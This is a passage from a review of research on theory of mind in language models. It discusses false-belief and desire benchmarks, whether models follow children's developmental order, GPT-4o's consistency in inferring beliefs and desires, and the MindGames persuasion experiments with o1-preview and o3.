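Even these two models were right about false beliefs only when the sentence contained a word such as "thinks". When it contained "looks for" instead, they did worse than chance, tending to choose the object's real location. Three-year-olds make the same mistake. Later training on instructions and preferred answers helped the largest model most with these harder sentences.

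The word "thinks" also misled the models. Late in training, the largest Olmo2 model began to say that a character "thinks" the object is in its old place even when she had watched someone move it. It seems to have learned, in part, that people who "think" something are usually wrong. It could easily have learned this from ordinary language because, as Rakoczy and colleagues noted, people mostly mention beliefs that are in doubt. A researcher who tested only false beliefs would have mistaken this habit for progress.

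The models generally learned to report plain facts, such as where the object was, before they could answer questions about false beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo2 learned grammar much earlier than it learned to handle false beliefs. The models' understanding was still patchy. When Rivière and colleagues asked where the person who had moved the object thought it was, the largest Olmo2 model's answer depended partly on whether the *other* character had been watching. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat.

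The largest Olmo2 model was among the best of the 41 open models tested in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), but it is much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may have learned to handle false beliefs in a different order or with fewer side effects.

### Longer stories and groups of people

The strongest models now do so well on the older tests that their scores tell us little about them, as work on the benchmark CogToM also showed. For *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), Getachew and Saparov wrote a program that generates new stories about people who move between rooms and see only what happens in the room they are in. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 100% on a five-event story that copied the Sally-Anne test. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the program.

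The researchers also made stories with 100 events and asked questions such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" For comparison, they asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. The two questions have the same answer, but the second specifies which event to look for. Most models did worse on the belief questions, so at least some of their difficulty was in working out which event had shaped the beliefs. GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.4 differed by only 9% on the belief questions.

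Newer models have improved much more at following group conversations. Kim and colleagues (2023) built a test called FANToM, in which people join and leave a conversation and so miss some of what the others say. The model must say what a person believes, who has heard a piece of information and who could answer a question about it. The strictest measure requires correct answers to all such questions about a piece of information. Graduate students scored 87.5%, while GPT-4, the best model in 2023, scored 12.3%.

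GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% in a rerun that used a fifth of the FANToM material, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. A language model marked the answers in the rerun, so the scores are not exactly comparable with those from 2023, but that is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

The newer models were good at choosing between two descriptions of what someone believed. They were worse at listing everyone who knew something, although both tasks depend on remembering who was present. The graduate students did about equally well on both. The models sometimes assumed that a latecomer had heard the earlier conversation, and sometimes left out someone who had clearly been listening because that person hadn't said so explicitly.

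FANToM also has some faulty questions. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he thinks she does, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena. Perfect agreement with the official answers is therefore not a sensible goal.

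### When the user is mistaken

In most of these tests, the mistaken person is a character in a story, but in a conversation with a chatbot it may be the user. Suppose a user writes that she believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and then asks whether she believes this. The correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false. A model that replies "No, it isn't visible from the Moon" has addressed whether the belief is true instead of whether she holds it.

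Suzgun and colleagues included questions of this kind in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), with matching questions about the beliefs of people called James and Mary. Models often failed to confirm that a speaker held a false belief, but did better when someone else held the same kind of belief. Misunderstanding the word "believe" therefore can't be the whole problem. One plausible reason is that developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, and the models do so even when a user asks what she herself believes.

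This could matter in practice because a tutor, for example, has to recognise a student's mistaken belief before correcting it. But a model may report a belief correctly and still not take it into account when it acts.

### Why researchers disagree

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that much of the dispute comes from people using two different standards. Under the first, a model has theory of mind if it gives the same answers as people to questions about mental states. Under the second, it must also reach those answers the way people do. A lookup table could give the same products as someone who knows how to multiply, so it would meet the first standard for multiplication but not the second.

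Researchers who argue for and against theory of mind in models can both be right. Most of the evidence for it, such as the results of Kosinski and of Strachan and colleagues, concerns the first standard. Most of the evidence against it comes from altered stories, which researchers such as Ullman use to argue that models don't reason as people do.

Hu and colleagues also point out that passing a test meant for people may show little about a machine. To test whether an animal recognises itself, psychologists sometimes put a red dot on its forehead and see whether it touches the dot when it looks in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it saw a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. The test could still be a good one for animals, because nobody has programmed them to pass it.

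The second standard is hard to apply because researchers don't agree on how people work out what others believe. People may use a theory of how minds work and reason backwards from actions, as in inverse planning. They may imagine themselves in the other person's place, or rely on simple cues. The work on lookbacks describes part of a model's method, but researchers have no equally detailed account of the human method to compare it with.

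Altered stories are also an imperfect test of what method a model uses. A model may fail because the story is confusing or requires some other kind of reasoning. It may succeed because its developers have trained it on the published examples, which Hu and colleagues call "training away" the problem. Newly generated stories such as Getachew and Saparov's avoid this second difficulty. They also show whether a model that does well on familiar stories will do as well on new ones, which is useful even to someone who cares only about the answers.

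## How well do language models reason about desires, and do they follow the children's order?

Language models usually answer correctly when a story says what each character wants. They are less reliable when they have to infer a desire from a conversation, although most of the models tested this way date from 2023 and 2024. Some tests make desires look easier than beliefs, as they are for children, and others make them look harder, mostly because the questions also differ in other ways. One study reports that models reverse the children's order, but simpler explanations could account for its evidence.

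### Fewer tests of desire

Researchers have tested models on desires much less than on beliefs. In *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) reviewed 21 theory of mind benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They sorted the benchmarks by the seven kinds of mental state that psychologists test in young children: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, perceptions and non-literal communication such as sarcasm. Ten benchmarks covered first-order beliefs and eleven intentions, but only four covered desires.

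Researchers could have given only one of those four, from 2010, to a model that reads only text. Two of the others showed simulated scenes without any text, and the third relied on photographs.

The gap is smaller if goals count as desires, because some of the eleven benchmarks on intentions also test whether a model can identify someone's goal. These benchmarks don't necessarily include discrepant-desire tasks, though. Ma and colleagues treat an intention as a choice that someone is committed to acting on, whereas a person can want something without planning to act on it.

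Several benchmarks have since added desires. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared their own benchmark, *CogToM*, with eleven earlier text benchmarks, of which ten covered beliefs and four covered desires. The newer benchmarks still have more questions about beliefs. *ToMBench*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), has 882 questions about beliefs and 180 about desires, and CogToM has more than twice as many about beliefs as about desires.

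### Four kinds of question about desire

The label "desire" covers questions that have little in common. Chen and colleagues wrote four kinds:

- **Multiple desires.** Mark wants a hamburger for lunch. On his way to buy one, a friend offers him a hamburger in return for help with his maths homework. What does Mark do after helping?
- **The influence of desires on actions and emotions.** One character wants to go to the park with another, who doesn't want to go. How can the first persuade the second?
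- **Contradictions between desires and actions.** A character says or does something that doesn't fit what he wants, and the model has to explain why.
- **Discrepant desires.** Li Hua goes hiking or camping every weekend, while Wang Fang, a librarian, likes to spend hers reading in a quiet library. He invites her out. Where does he plan to spend the weekend with her?

The table compares ten models from 2023 with twenty Chinese graduate students, who completed the test between them. All the scores are for the Chinese version of the test, and GPT-4 is the November 2023 release.

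| Kind of question | Number of questions | People | GPT-4 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple desires | 20 | 100% | 95% | 69% |
| Influence on actions and emotions | 100 | 72% | 59% | 50% |
| Contradictions with actions | 40 | 78% | 75% | 61% |
| Discrepant desires | 20 | 70% | 50% | 46% |

GPT-4 was close to the students on multiple desires and on contradictions. It was furthest behind on discrepant desires, the kind that children master first, but that gap comes from only four questions out of 20.

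The example about Li Hua also shows why a wrong answer to one of these questions may be weak evidence about theory of mind. He might take Wang Fang hiking because he likes it, or to the library because she does. A reader who understands that their tastes differ still has to guess which of them he is trying to please. The question about Mr. Jones and his carrot avoids this ambiguity because the experimenter asks only what Mr. Jones will choose for himself.

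Questions about persuasion have a similar weakness. In a CogToM story, a child wants to go to an amusement park, and her father objects that it will be noisy. The official answer is that she should look up what the park has done to reduce noise. Another option is to suggest going on a weekday, when the park is quieter. Both answers show that she understood her father's objection. GPT-5.1 helped write the questions and supplied an answer to each. The two people who checked its work both disagreed with its answer to 17% of the persuasion questions, though they almost always agreed with its answers to other questions about desire.

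### When the story says what someone wants

Most of the desire questions in CogToM are simpler. In one story, Luna and Lluvia are twins celebrating their birthday. Luna wants hotpot, Lluvia wants steamed fish, their father suggests pizza and their mother wants to cook at home. The model has to predict where Luna would take the family if the choice were hers, and how Lluvia would feel if they all went for hotpot.

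This story resembles the one about Susi and Tom's boat because the family can't follow both twins' wishes, and its questions are much the same. A model can answer them correctly by finding the sentence that says what Luna wants and checking whether it matches the outcome. This lets it predict what she will do without inferring her desire.

Tong and colleagues gave the benchmark to 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Across the desire category, most scores were between 80% and 95%. The models averaged about 95% on stories about multiple desires, in which an interruption delays a character's plan. For example, Tom finds some money and starts thinking about how to use it. His aunt then offers to pay him for picking apples. The correct answer is that he will go to the shops afterwards.

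This story doesn't state that Tom wants to buy something, but no other option fits what he was thinking about. It also doesn't contrast his desire with a different one, so a model will answer correctly if it simply predicts that people spend money they find.

### When the model has to work it out

People bargaining over supplies often hint at what they want or ask for more than they need. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used 395 conversations in which two people pretended to be neighbours at a campsite and divided up packages of food, water and firewood. After each round, the model had to say which item each person wanted most, second most and least. If the conversation hadn't yet revealed this, the right answer was "not given". An answer counted only if all three parts were correct.

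GPT-4, the best of six models from 2023, gave the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 91% for three graduate students. It was right throughout a conversation only 18% of the time, compared with 75% for the students. The models often named an item when nobody had yet said what they wanted.

However, these scores depend heavily on how Chan and colleagues asked the question. On the same conversations, GPT-4 scored 63% when they asked for the most wanted, second most wanted and least wanted items separately within a single question, 40% when they split this into three questions, and 20% when they asked for a ranking.

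Some of the errors had little to do with desires. GPT-4 might correctly identify water as the item a negotiator wanted most and food as the one they wanted least, then answer that there was no information about the middle item, even though only firewood was left. The low scores therefore understate how often GPT-4 could identify what a negotiator wanted.

The official answers are also interpretations, because the benchmark uses the order of preference that trained readers inferred from the conversation so far rather than the real order each negotiator received before it began. In one conversation, a negotiator said "I really need food too", showed little interest in water, and asked for all three packages of firewood and two of food. The readers ranked food first. One round later, the negotiator offered to accept only one package of food but still wanted all the firewood, and the readers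 moved firewood to the top. The negotiator may have wanted firewood most all along, or may have given up some food to reach a deal.

In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by recording the speakers' "thoughts". The speakers were two copies of a language model, Llama 3, playing characters with different goals and personalities. Before each line, the model wrote a private thought that the other copy could not see. For conversations about desires, the researchers made one character's thoughts begin with "I want" and the other's with "I think that he/she wants". Other conversations covered beliefs, intentions, emotions and knowledge in the same way.

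The model being tested reads only the spoken lines. It has to choose, from four options, what a character was thinking at a particular point in the conversation. The three wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other points, so the model has to find the desire that fits that line, and knowing what the character wants in general isn't enough.

Hiding the thoughts also leads to more misunderstandings. The researchers collected cases in which one character was wrong about what the other was thinking, for example by assuming that she wanted something she did not. Human judges found such mistakes in 51% of a sample of exchanges when the characters' thoughts and instructions were both hidden, and in 31% when neither was.

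GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, correctly identified what a character wanted 82% of the time. It was right 76% of the time about what one character thought the other wanted, and 72% when that character was mistaken. People scored 94%, 84% and 78% on the same three kinds of question, but they answered only 32 of each, so a single answer changes a score by about three percentage points.

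### Are desires easier than beliefs?

The benchmarks give conflicting results. The table shows scores for people and one model on each one. The model is a 2023 version of GPT-4 in the first two rows and GPT-4o mini in the other three.

| Test | People: desire | People: belief | Model: desire | Model: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Chinese version | about 80% | 89% | 68% | 84% |
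| Chan and colleagues | 91% | 91% | 63% | 58% |
| Shinoda and colleagues, first-order | 94% | 88% | 82% | 76% |
| Shinoda and colleagues, second-order | 84% | 88% | 76% | 65% |
| Shinoda and colleagues, second-order and mistaken | 78% | 84% | 72% | 60% |

In the first row, GPT-4 scores higher on beliefs than on desires, but so do the students, who have certainly mastered both. The desire questions must therefore be harder in other ways, as those about persuasion and Li Hua are. Chen and colleagues also point out that their false-belief stories follow fixed templates and that models have probably seen many similar ones. GPT-4 even outscored the students on these stories, which fits the experiential explanation of the children's order.

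In the second row, Chan and colleagues' belief questions ask what one negotiator thinks the other wants. These are second-order questions about desires, so the row doesn't really compare desires with beliefs about the world. In the paper's sample conversation, each negotiator is right about the other's preferences in every round, so the belief and desire questions have the same answers. This would explain why the students did equally well on both. GPT-4 scored about five points lower on the belief questions, probably because they add the step of working out what one negotiator thinks about the other's desires.

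ToMATO provides the closest comparison, because its questions about beliefs and desires have the same form and their wrong options come from the same kind of source. All nine models scored 5 to 13 points higher on desires than on beliefs at the first order. They also all scored higher on desires at the second order, both overall and when the character was mistaken. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that desires are easier than beliefs for models, as they are for children.

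They also tested a simple program that always chose the option sharing the most words with the question. It scored 32% on first-order desires and 41% on first-order beliefs. Matching words would therefore have helped more with beliefs, so this shortcut can't explain why the models did better on desires.

Bianco and colleagues left open whether second-order desires are easier to understand than second-order beliefs. The desires were apparently easier for these models. The people showed no advantage on desires, but the differences in their scores amount to one or two questions.

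Even this comparison is less closely matched than the one in Wellman and Woolley's stories about Betsy and Sam, because ToMATO's desire and belief questions come from different conversations. Each character also had a goal, such as persuading the other, so they probably spent much of their time talking about what they wanted. But a thought beginning "I think" could be about almost anything. Desires may have been easier to identify because the characters mentioned them more.

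### The broccoli test for language models

Tong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark has 46 tasks and 8,513 questions. GPT-5.1 drafted most of the questions from examples, and people then checked the drafts. One task is based on the broccoli study, and the models did much worse on it than on other questions about desire, averaging about 60%, compared with about 95% on questions about multiple desires. Mixtral, a model from 2023, fell from nearly 100% to about 65%, and a small Llama 2 model scored below 20%.

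The researchers ordered six of their tasks by the age at which children master the original versions, from the broccoli task (earliest) to a task about hidden emotions (latest). Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% in that order, so it generally did better on the tasks that children master later. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on an earlier task, "see-know", which involves judging who knows something from what they have seen.

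Tong and colleagues call this a "developmental inversion". They compare it to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is often easier for machines than perception and other skills that people acquire in infancy. They suggest that the models imitate theory of mind using patterns in text, whereas children develop it through their senses and bodies.

Adults seem to find the broccoli task easy. The two people who independently answered each question agreed every time on this task, but only 86% of the time on hidden emotions. If a model does much better on hidden emotions than on the broccoli task, different tasks are hard for it than for people.

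### What went wrong with the broccoli

In the example Tong and colleagues print, a character called Ayaka tastes three foods. She makes a disgusted face at the carrot and says it is bad, looks happy with the broccoli and says it is delicious, and looks pained by the cookie and says it is not good. She then holds out her hand and asks for a little more. The model reads that "you" love cookies and dislike broccoli and carrots, and has to choose whether you would hand her broccoli, cookies, a carrot or an orange.

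The story describes Ayaka's expressions and quotes her opinions, so the task doesn't require perception. In this respect it is easier than the original experiment, in which the infants had to interpret the experimenter's reactions themselves. Lack of a body is therefore an unconvincing explanation for the mistakes.

Bad luck and a preference for certain positions in the list are also unlikely to explain Qwen's 5%. The task had 112 questions, and the researchers asked the models each one five times with the options in different orders, in both Chinese and English. A model that guessed among the four options, or always chose the first, would have scored about 25%. To score 5%, Qwen must have favored a wrong answer.

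If the wrong answer was usually the cookie, there are at least three possible reasons:

- Qwen may have given Ayaka the food that it had been told to like. This would resemble the mistake that 14-month-olds seemed to make with the crackers.
- It may have assumed that Ayaka had ordinary tastes, since most people prefer cookies to broccoli.
- It may have picked the food that the question had just described as enjoyable, without considering who enjoyed it.

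Researchers could separate the first two by swapping the tastes, so that "you" love broccoli and Ayaka loves cookies. A model that projects its assigned taste would give her the broccoli, and one that relies on ordinary tastes would correctly choose the cookie. To test for the third, they could replace "you" with another character, or mention that character's tastes before Ayaka's.

The task also lacks the comparison that made Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment informative, between the half of the infants who shared the experimenter's tastes and the half who didn't. Tong and colleagues describe the two people's preferences in their task as different, so it can't show whether a model that fails would have succeeded if the preferences had matched.

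The use of "you" may itself make a task harder. The model has no preference of its own when Luna and Lluvia disagree about dinner, but the broccoli task gives it one that it then has to ignore, and this is where the executive explanation predicts difficulty. Still, using "you" doesn't always cause problems. In another task, the model has to write about snow to one pen pal who knows it well and another who has never seen it, and the average score on such letters was over 70%.

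### Old models and unwritten reasoning

Weak models from 2023 lower the average on the broccoli task, but they can't explain the whole drop. Six of the 22 models date from that year. Mixtral scored about 65%, so even if the other five had scored zero, the remaining 16 would have averaged only about 78%. That is still well below the 95% average on multiple desires, which includes the 2023 models.

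Five of those 16 newer models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the strongest ones may have done considerably better than 78%. When GPT-5.1 wrote questions for the broccoli task, both people who checked them agreed with every answer it supplied. Answering one's own question is easier than answering someone else's, but the checkers' agreement suggests that GPT-5.1 understands what the task requires. Tong and colleagues single out the see-know task, not the broccoli task, as surprisingly hard even for the leading models.

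The instructions may have made both tasks harder by requiring models to choose an option without giving any explanation or reasoning. This probably made little difference for a small model on the broccoli task. Chen and colleagues tested their models with and without written reasoning, and the average score on desires was slightly lower with reasoning, falling from 55% to 53% in Chinese and from 53% to 50% in English. Qwen-14B-Chat, a larger relative of the model that scored 5%, did no better with reasoning on discrepant desires in Chinese and did worse in English.

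Stronger models may benefit more from written reasoning. With it, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 40% to 65% on discrepant desires in English but fell from 70% to 65% in Chinese. With 20 questions in each language, neither change is reliable. False-belief tasks provide better evidence, as newer models that reason before answering perform much better on altered stories.

Reasoning could matter a good deal for the see-know task. In the printed example, you are in a room with Kazuha, Ayaka, Shogun and Yoimiya, who is asleep. Kazuha shows a picture of a maple tree and says there is treasure under it. Shogun leaves and Kokomi comes in. Kazuha then shows a picture of a cherry tree and says there is treasure under that one too. The model has to identify who knows as much as you do, who would dig under the maple and who would dig under the cherry tree.

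The answer to the first question is Ayaka, but finding it requires keeping track of who was present and awake for each announcement. This is far more demanding than the knowledge-access task on the children's scale, which involves only one character and one container, so the age at which children master that task is a poor guide to how hard this question should be. A person who had to answer instantly, without working through the list of names, might well get it wrong.

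By contrast, the printed example about hidden emotions has a fairly obvious answer. A teacher reads out a boy's mistakes in front of the class, and his classmates laugh. He smiles and jokes about his writing. The model has to choose whether he is really happy, nervous, sad or excited. Most people would feel bad in his place, so a model can choose "sad" without comparing what he shows with what he feels. It then has to choose the reason he seemed not to mind, and only one option mentions covering up embarrassment.

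GPT-5.1's scores of 62% and 96% may therefore show mainly that keeping track of several people is harder than recognising a familiar situation. The lowest scores in the benchmark fit this explanation. They were on tasks about what someone can see from another position, where the median score was only about 20%. In one task, a die has pictures in place of numbers, and the model must work out which picture someone on the other side sees. It has to convert the picture to a number, subtract that from seven and convert the result back to a picture, without writing anything down.

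### Which is harder and which comes first

Tong and colleagues compared finished models on different tasks, although the word "developmental" suggests that they followed models as they learned. Their comparison shows which tasks are harder for those models, but not which abilities the models acquired first. For children, psychologists can often infer the order of acquisition from the difficulty of the tasks, because they have tested children of different ages.

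Qwen's scores can't support the same inference. Suppose Qwen learned early in training that people have different tastes, and later training as a chatbot made it give more weight to anything the user says about "you". It would then fail the broccoli task even though it had learned the relevant ability first. Something similar happened to the Olmo2 model that began to misjudge true beliefs late in its training.

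The models don't even share a reversed order. Qwen's lowest score was on the broccoli task, while Tong and colleagues report an unexpected dip for GPT-5.1 on the see-know task. If the tasks formed a scale for models as they do for children, a model that passed the hardest task would also pass the others, whether the order matched the children's or reversed it.

To find out what models learn first, researchers would have to test saved copies of one model from different points in its training, as Rivière and colleagues did for false beliefs. Shinoda and colleagues suggest using their benchmark this way for each kind of mental state. Pairs of questions like those about Betsy and Sam would be better for comparing desires with beliefs. If the model began to answer one kind correctly before the other, the difference would be less likely to come from story length, the number of characters or the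 wording of the options.

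## Can language models combine beliefs and desires to predict and change behaviour?

Language models can predict a person's simple choice by combining what she believes with what she wants, and some can work out which facts would change that choice. They have done worse at inferring beliefs and desires from actions, and at learning about them in conversation. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4o, o1-preview and o3, OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025.

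An action depends on both beliefs and desires, so separate scores for each can't show whether a model can combine them. *Social-R1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 93% on questions about beliefs and 66% on questions about desires. A model could earn such scores by finding the statements that Anna wants tea and that she thinks it is in the left drawer, and still fail to work out which drawer she will open.

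A working theory of mind must also let someone infer desires from actions as well as predict actions from desires. If Anna thinks the tea is in a drawer, someone who predicts that she will open it when she wants tea should also infer that she probably wants tea when they see her open it. If a model makes that prediction but infers that she wants coffee, its two answers don't come from the same idea of how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

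### A box, a basket and two films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested both directions. In their stories, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket in the opposite corner of the room. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes either both fruits or only one. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open.

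The stories cover nine combinations of beliefs about the two containers, nine combinations of actual contents and three sets of tastes, making 243 in total. The researchers gave GPT-4o all of them and compared its answers with a rule meant to capture how people reason. Under this rule, Jason opens the box to avoid walking to the basket, unless he thinks only the basket holds something he likes. The researchers also tried versions of the rule that left out his beliefs, his desires or the effort of walking.

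They then changed the setting but kept the logic. Jason's counterpart is at a foreign film festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, so the wait replaces the walk. Both films last two hours. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and he has beliefs about which kind each one is. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with each version of the rule.

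| What the rule takes into account | Containers | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and cost | 87% | 60% |
| Desires and cost | 66% | 49% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28% | 25% |
| Cost alone | 74% | 45% |

GPT-4o's answers agreed best with the full rule in both settings, but they agreed with it much less often when the stories were about films. Its predictions for matching stories in the two settings were only moderately correlated (r = 0.48). Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract understanding of how mental states cause behaviour, because that understanding should carry over from fruit to films.

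The percentages also make it possible to work out where GPT-4o went wrong. In 72 of the 243 stories, the character thinks that exactly one option offers something he likes, so his beliefs and desires settle the choice. In the other 171, the two options suit him equally well or equally badly, and only the walk or the wait matters. The version without cost can't choose between them there. If the researchers counted that as disagreement, GPT-4o agreed with the full rule this often:

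| What settles the choice | Containers | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | 68 of 72 | 61 of 72 |
| The walk or the wait | 144 of 171 | 85 of 171 |

By this calculation, GPT-4o usually combined beliefs and desires correctly in both settings. Almost all of the drop came from stories in which only the wait mattered, where it did no better than guessing. Muchovej and colleagues also suspect that the change from walking to waiting caused the drop. Waiting is also a less obvious drawback, because someone at a festival might welcome an hour and a half for dinner. The film result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o can't combine beliefs with desires.

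### Do predictions and inferences agree?

The researchers next told GPT-4o what the containers held and what Jason chose, and asked it to infer his mental states. Sometimes they also gave it his desires and asked for his beliefs, sometimes they gave it his beliefs and asked for his desires, and sometimes they gave it neither and asked for both.

Muchovej and colleagues checked these inferences in two ways. For the strict check, they applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions, as in inverse planning, to calculate what it should infer. In the container stories, the correlations between its actual inferences and the calculated ones were roughly zero or negative. For the lenient check, they fed each inferred state back to GPT-4o and tested only whether it then predicted the action Jason had taken. The table gives the results of the lenient check, which they expected a consistent model to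 pass nearly every time.

| What GPT-4o had to infer | Containers | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 58% | 83% |
| Both | 56% | 89% |

Both actions appear equally often in this test, so a model that picked mental states at random would pass about half the time. For containers, GPT-4o's inferences about desires were hardly better than chance, although it had predicted actions well in the same setting. This is the best evidence in the study that its predictions and inferences don't come from a single model of Jason. Muchovej and colleagues go further and call the predictions and inferences unrelated. That claim is too strong for the film stories, where most of the inferences passed, although the 89% pass rate comes from only 18 cases.

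GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs were similar in the two settings (r = 0.78), but its inferences about desires were not (r = 0.18). Many of the actions reveal little about desires. For example, if Jason thinks that both containers hold both fruits, he will open the box whichever fruit he prefers. In such cases, a consistent model should be equally unsure in both settings, but small differences between its guesses can lower the correlation substantially.

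One objection to studies like this is that a language model does not have to reason about minds as people do. This partly applies to the comparison with the full rule, which assumes that people dislike walking and waiting, but it applies less to the later checks, which compare GPT-4o only with itself. A model with strange but consistent assumptions about why people act would pass those checks. A model with inconsistent assumptions could do harm, for example by inferring from a user's actions that she wants one thing and then planning as if she wanted another.

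People might not meet such a high standard either, and the paper reports no human scores for these checks. An earlier paper, *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), tested both directions. People correctly inferred a belief from an action 82% of the time when the belief was true and 72% when it was false. Most of the models in that study did worse than chance.

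Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to fail in similar ways, but they tested only a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Newer models that reason before they answer do much better on altered false-belief stories, and they may be more consistent here too.

### Finding out what someone knows and wants

The stories about Jason state most of what the model needs to know about him. In conversation, people often have to ask. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a persuasion game called MindGames in which asking is essential. One player, the persuader, tries to get another, the target, to choose a particular policy. A typical round goes like this:

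1. There are three proposals for regulating AI, called A, B and C. Each affects safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose A.
2. The target knows only five of the effects and at first prefers C.
3. The persuader asks what the target knows and what it cares about. The target answers truthfully, but it never volunteers anything.
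4. The persuader reveals that A would speed up development, which the target likes, and that C would make AI less safe. The target switches to A.
5. If the persuader went on to reveal that B would both speed up development and increase public trust, the target would switch again, to B.

The persuader therefore has to reveal two of the missing facts and hold back the other two, and it cannot lie. The target is a computer program that always chooses the proposal that best fits its values, given what it knows, so flattery and eloquence have no effect on it.

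In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask questions to find out the target's knowledge and values, while in the "revealed" condition the persuader can see both from the start and could win with a single message. The 124 human participants won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but only about 18% of hidden ones, which was not reliably better than the 10% baseline the researchers set for winning by luck.

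That allowance was generous. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

$$P_{\text{win}} = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The result peaks at 7.5% with six facts.

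To win a revealed game, a player must work out how a new belief, together with the target's desires, will change the target's choice. o1-preview did this far better than people did. In hidden games, it tended to start revealing facts before it had learned enough, with an average of 2.3 in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while none of the five models did so in more than 23%. People also won more often as the conversation went on, but the models did not.

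Two small changes to the game helped o1-preview. Showing it a successful game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%. When it had to choose on each turn between asking and revealing, it won 80% of the time, about as often as when it could see everything. Hinting that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the results suggest that o1-preview could use the answers but seldom asked for them.

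*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why ordinary tests miss this weakness. Using theory of mind means first deciding that someone's mental state matters, then working out what it is. Most tests cover only the second step, because a question such as "Where does Bob think the ball is?" gives away that Bob's beliefs matter. When Wagner and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many layers of belief each question in two benchmarks involved, it was nearly always right. The instructions for MindGames contain no clue that anyone's mental state matters.

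### Persuading a program and persuading people

In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested o3, a newer reasoning model. They also replaced the program with human targets, who either played a role with assigned values or used their own. The table shows how often each persuader won.

| Target | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
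|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own values | revealed | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 showed the same pattern as o1-preview. It did ask questions in hidden games, 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for people. But it also revealed 5.3 facts per game, about twice as many as people did, which made it much more likely to reveal a harmful one. Its success rate was 6%, about what a persuader would achieve by revealing facts at random.

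When the targets were people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, although its lead in the hidden games was not statistically significant. It asked human targets with assigned values only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still won half the time. The researchers calculated that the facts it revealed in those games would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. The same was true of the facts the human persuaders revealed, so both must have succeeded mostly by other means.

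Human targets made the game easier in several ways. Some said what they wanted without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, the program always kept its first choice, but a person might choose the one the persuader wanted. Targets with their own values could also change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. Targets with assigned values never made choices that were worse for them than the program's would have been, so they were not simply making mistakes.

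There were few human games, and the 94% comes from only 18 of them. The researchers also had to drop many games because the target's first choice did not fit his or her values. Still, o3's results against the program and against people differed greatly, so a model's success at persuading people is poor evidence that it has worked out what they believe and want.

Moore and colleagues suggest that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on learned associations. The results against the program can be explained without this difference. o3 won 65% of revealed games, in which it had to work out how a new belief would affect a choice, while people won only 22%. The researchers acknowledge that o3 may have failed in hidden games because it had trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of information, or because the program was so unhelpful. A persuader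 may have to keep track of seventeen pieces of information, which probably held people back too.

### Giving characters beliefs by moving them around

Later models have narrowed at least part of the gap. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, a model can send both of them there, send Liam out, and then move Ava somewhere else. Harder tasks combined several goals or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs.

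For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same events had already happened and asked the model who believed what. The table compares the two versions on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. A model had to answer every question about a story correctly to pass.

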